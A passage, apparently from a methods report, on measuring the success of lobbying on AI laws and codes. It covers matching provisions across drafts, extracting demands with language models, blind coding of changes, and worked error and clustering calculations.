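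A safer method is to compare each provision with every provision in the next draft, whatever its number, and have a person pick the match from the most similar ones. The method has to allow for splits and mergers, such as the EU code's merger of automated research into loss of human oversight. A person should also check every provision that seems to have no successor, because one that the program wrongly lists as deleted could look like a victory for companies.

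### Recording what each group asked for

A language model can extract the demands, provided it supports each one with an exact quotation. Bertaglia and colleagues did this for 4,322 responses to a consultation on a planned EU consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Their model produced 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% of them matched the source text. The model therefore rarely invented quotations, but the match rate doesn't measure whether it interpreted them correctly or found every demand. Researchers would have to check both by reading a sample of whole papers, including passages from which the model extracted nothing.

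Each demand needs its own record, whether or not it succeeded. The table shows how three demands described earlier would look.

| Demand | Next draft | Direction of the change | Granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce and allies, July 2025: 60 days to correct a violation of SB 53, not 30 | No correction period | Stronger | No |
| Anthropic, July 2024: companies publish redacted safety protocols instead of filing them with the state | Companies do both | Stronger | Partly |
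| Dot Europe: no registration for AI systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | The Commission proposes this | Weaker | Yes, but the final law restores registration |

As the last row shows, the study needs an entry for each version of the law, because a group can win a request at one stage and lose it at the next.

Trade associations and their members often send the same request, as do coordinated campaign groups. The researchers should group identical demands and count each group once, then repeat the analysis with every letter counted separately. Length is another problem, because a longer submission makes more demands and so has more chances of a match. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written feedback on US rules, found that length, topic and agency were important signals of whether an agency took up a comment.

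### Matching by wording and by meaning

Local alignment, the method used on state bills, is still worth running because a long shared passage is strong evidence of copying. But it works less well when a drafter reorders or rephrases the text. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (Kim, Griggs and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two wilderness bills that require an official to file a map with the same two congressional committees but name the committees in opposite orders.

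Researchers trained language models to recognise pairs of similar passages in bills. Nine annotators sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress into five categories, from unrelated to identical. The models processed both texts of a pair together and learned to predict the category. The researchers also made 10,000 artificial pairs by deleting, inserting and swapping words in real subsections, and trained a model on these before training it on the human labels.

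The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five categories. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect method would score 100.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Local alignment | 37.7 |
| Trained model, human labels only | 76.8 |
| Trained model, artificial pairs and then human labels | 79.9 |

The trained model was much better overall, but it scored only 51.9 on partially related pairs, where the human annotators also agreed least. A study of lobbying would encounter such pairs most often, since drafters usually grant part of a request. The model's advantage was also smaller on a different task, categorizing sections related to the Affordable Care Act that other researchers had labelled. Kim and colleagues found that it chose the right category 52% of the time, compared with 43% for alignment.

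A letter and a law differ in style far more than two bills do, so a model trained on bills may not work well on letters. Large language models are more flexible because a researcher can describe the task in words. Fan and Yao used GPT-5 to classify whether a comment addressed a particular duty and whether it supported or opposed that duty. On 100 pairs, its answers agreed well with those of two human readers on the first question and somewhat less well on the second. Newer models would probably do better, but researchers would need hand-labelled pairs from AI laws to check this.

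It also helps if the model gives reasons for its answers. In *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), which compares ways of linking software requirements to legal provisions, GPT-4o gave a reason for each link so that an analyst could decide whether to accept it. In a study of lobbying, the model should quote the request and the changed text and state whether the change grants the request, goes against it or does neither, because a similarity score alone can't distinguish these outcomes.

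Researchers can check the matching program with little extra work by running it on changes that drafters made before a letter was written. The letter can't have caused those changes, so the matches show how often the program finds agreement without influence.

### Coding direction without knowing who asked

People should code whether each change makes a provision stronger or weaker before they see any lobbying demands and without knowing which groups lobbied on the provision. They could also see the two versions in random order, so that a belief that laws usually get weaker doesn't affect their answers.

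Fan and Yao's audit shows why this step still needs people. They first used text similarity to separate minor edits from substantive changes. Then they read 150 pairs themselves, without seeing the program's labels, and judged whether each change would require a regulated company to behave differently. Among the 116 most contested duties, the program labelled 58 as minor edits, but the human readers counted 15. The other changes altered only a few words but changed the substance considerably.

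The two readers disagreed on only six of the 150 pairs, but they had also written the paper, and people who design a scheme together may overlook the same flaws in it. A study of AI laws would do better to use outside readers with different views, because many experts in the field have worked for companies or campaign groups.

### A worked error calculation

In an invented example, researchers check 400 pairs by hand, each made up of one demand and the change most likely to satisfy it.

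| | Demand granted | Demand not granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reports a match | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Program reports no match | 20 | 290 | 310 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

The program's precision is 60/90, or 67%, because a third of its matches are false. Its recall is 60/80, or 75%, because it misses a quarter of the granted demands. It agrees with the researchers on 350 of the 400 pairs, or 87.5%, but that figure overstates how well it performs because most pairs are easy to reject.

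Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this. The program says yes 22.5% of the time and the researchers 20%, so they would agree on 66.5% of pairs by chance (0.225 × 0.2 + 0.775 × 0.8). Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

(0.875 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human coders in Kim and colleagues' study had an average kappa of 0.81. In Fan and Yao's audit, text similarity had a kappa of only 0.14 with human readers when classifying changes as minor or substantive.

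An error rate that differs between groups is more dangerous than a high one. Suppose that companies and safety groups each made 200 of the 400 demands and won 20% of their own. If the program recognised more of the companies' successes because they wrote in legal language, the companies would wrongly appear more successful.

| | Companies | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 200 | 200 |
| Really granted | 40 | 40 |
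| Granted and found by the program | 36 | 24 |
| False matches | 15 | 15 |
| Apparent success rate | 25.5% | 19.5% |

The companies now seem clearly more successful, although the program's errors create the whole gap. Correcting both groups with the overall precision and recall would still give rates of about 23% and 17%, so the researchers have to measure the errors separately for each group. The errors could realistically differ between groups, since *DOCKET* found that language models agreed most with comments from government and industry, whose authors write in a style similar to the models' own.

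The hand-checked sample can also overstate the program's precision. Researchers usually include plenty of likely matches, because a random sample would contain very few. In this sample, 20% of the pairs were real matches. If the share in the full collection were 5%, the same program would find 375 real matches in every 10,000 pairs and report about 890 false ones, so its precision would fall from 67% to 30%.

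Errors also build up from step to step. If the program finds 85% of the demands, links 90% of the provisions correctly and recognises 75% of the matches, it will detect only about 57% of the successes, assuming the errors are independent. Researchers should therefore test the whole process on a few complete laws, as well as testing each step.

### Few laws and missing papers

Once the errors are under control, the researchers can compare how often companies, safety groups and governments got what they asked for. Thousands of demands would make these comparisons look more precise than they are, because demands on the same law tend to succeed or fail together and only about ten major AI laws and codes have usable drafts.

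Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of demands by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of demands per law and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes within a law are. If 400 demands are spread evenly over eight laws and *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the 400 demands provide about as much information as 37 independent ones.

That might be enough to detect a large difference between companies and safety groups within the same laws. There are too few laws to show whether lobbying works better in Brussels than in Sacramento, or whether public attention protects safety rules, because both questions require comparing whole laws. Adding AI bills from other US states would help, though many are copied from one another and so are not independent cases.

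Collecting more documents cannot make up for private papers that nobody has released. A success rate for the EU's code of practice, for example, would cover only the groups whose comments were published or leaked. Companies may also ask in private for the changes they most expect to get, in which case a study of their public letters would understate their success. When a freedom of information release includes a private paper from a company that also answered a public consultation, researchers can check how far its private and public demands differ.
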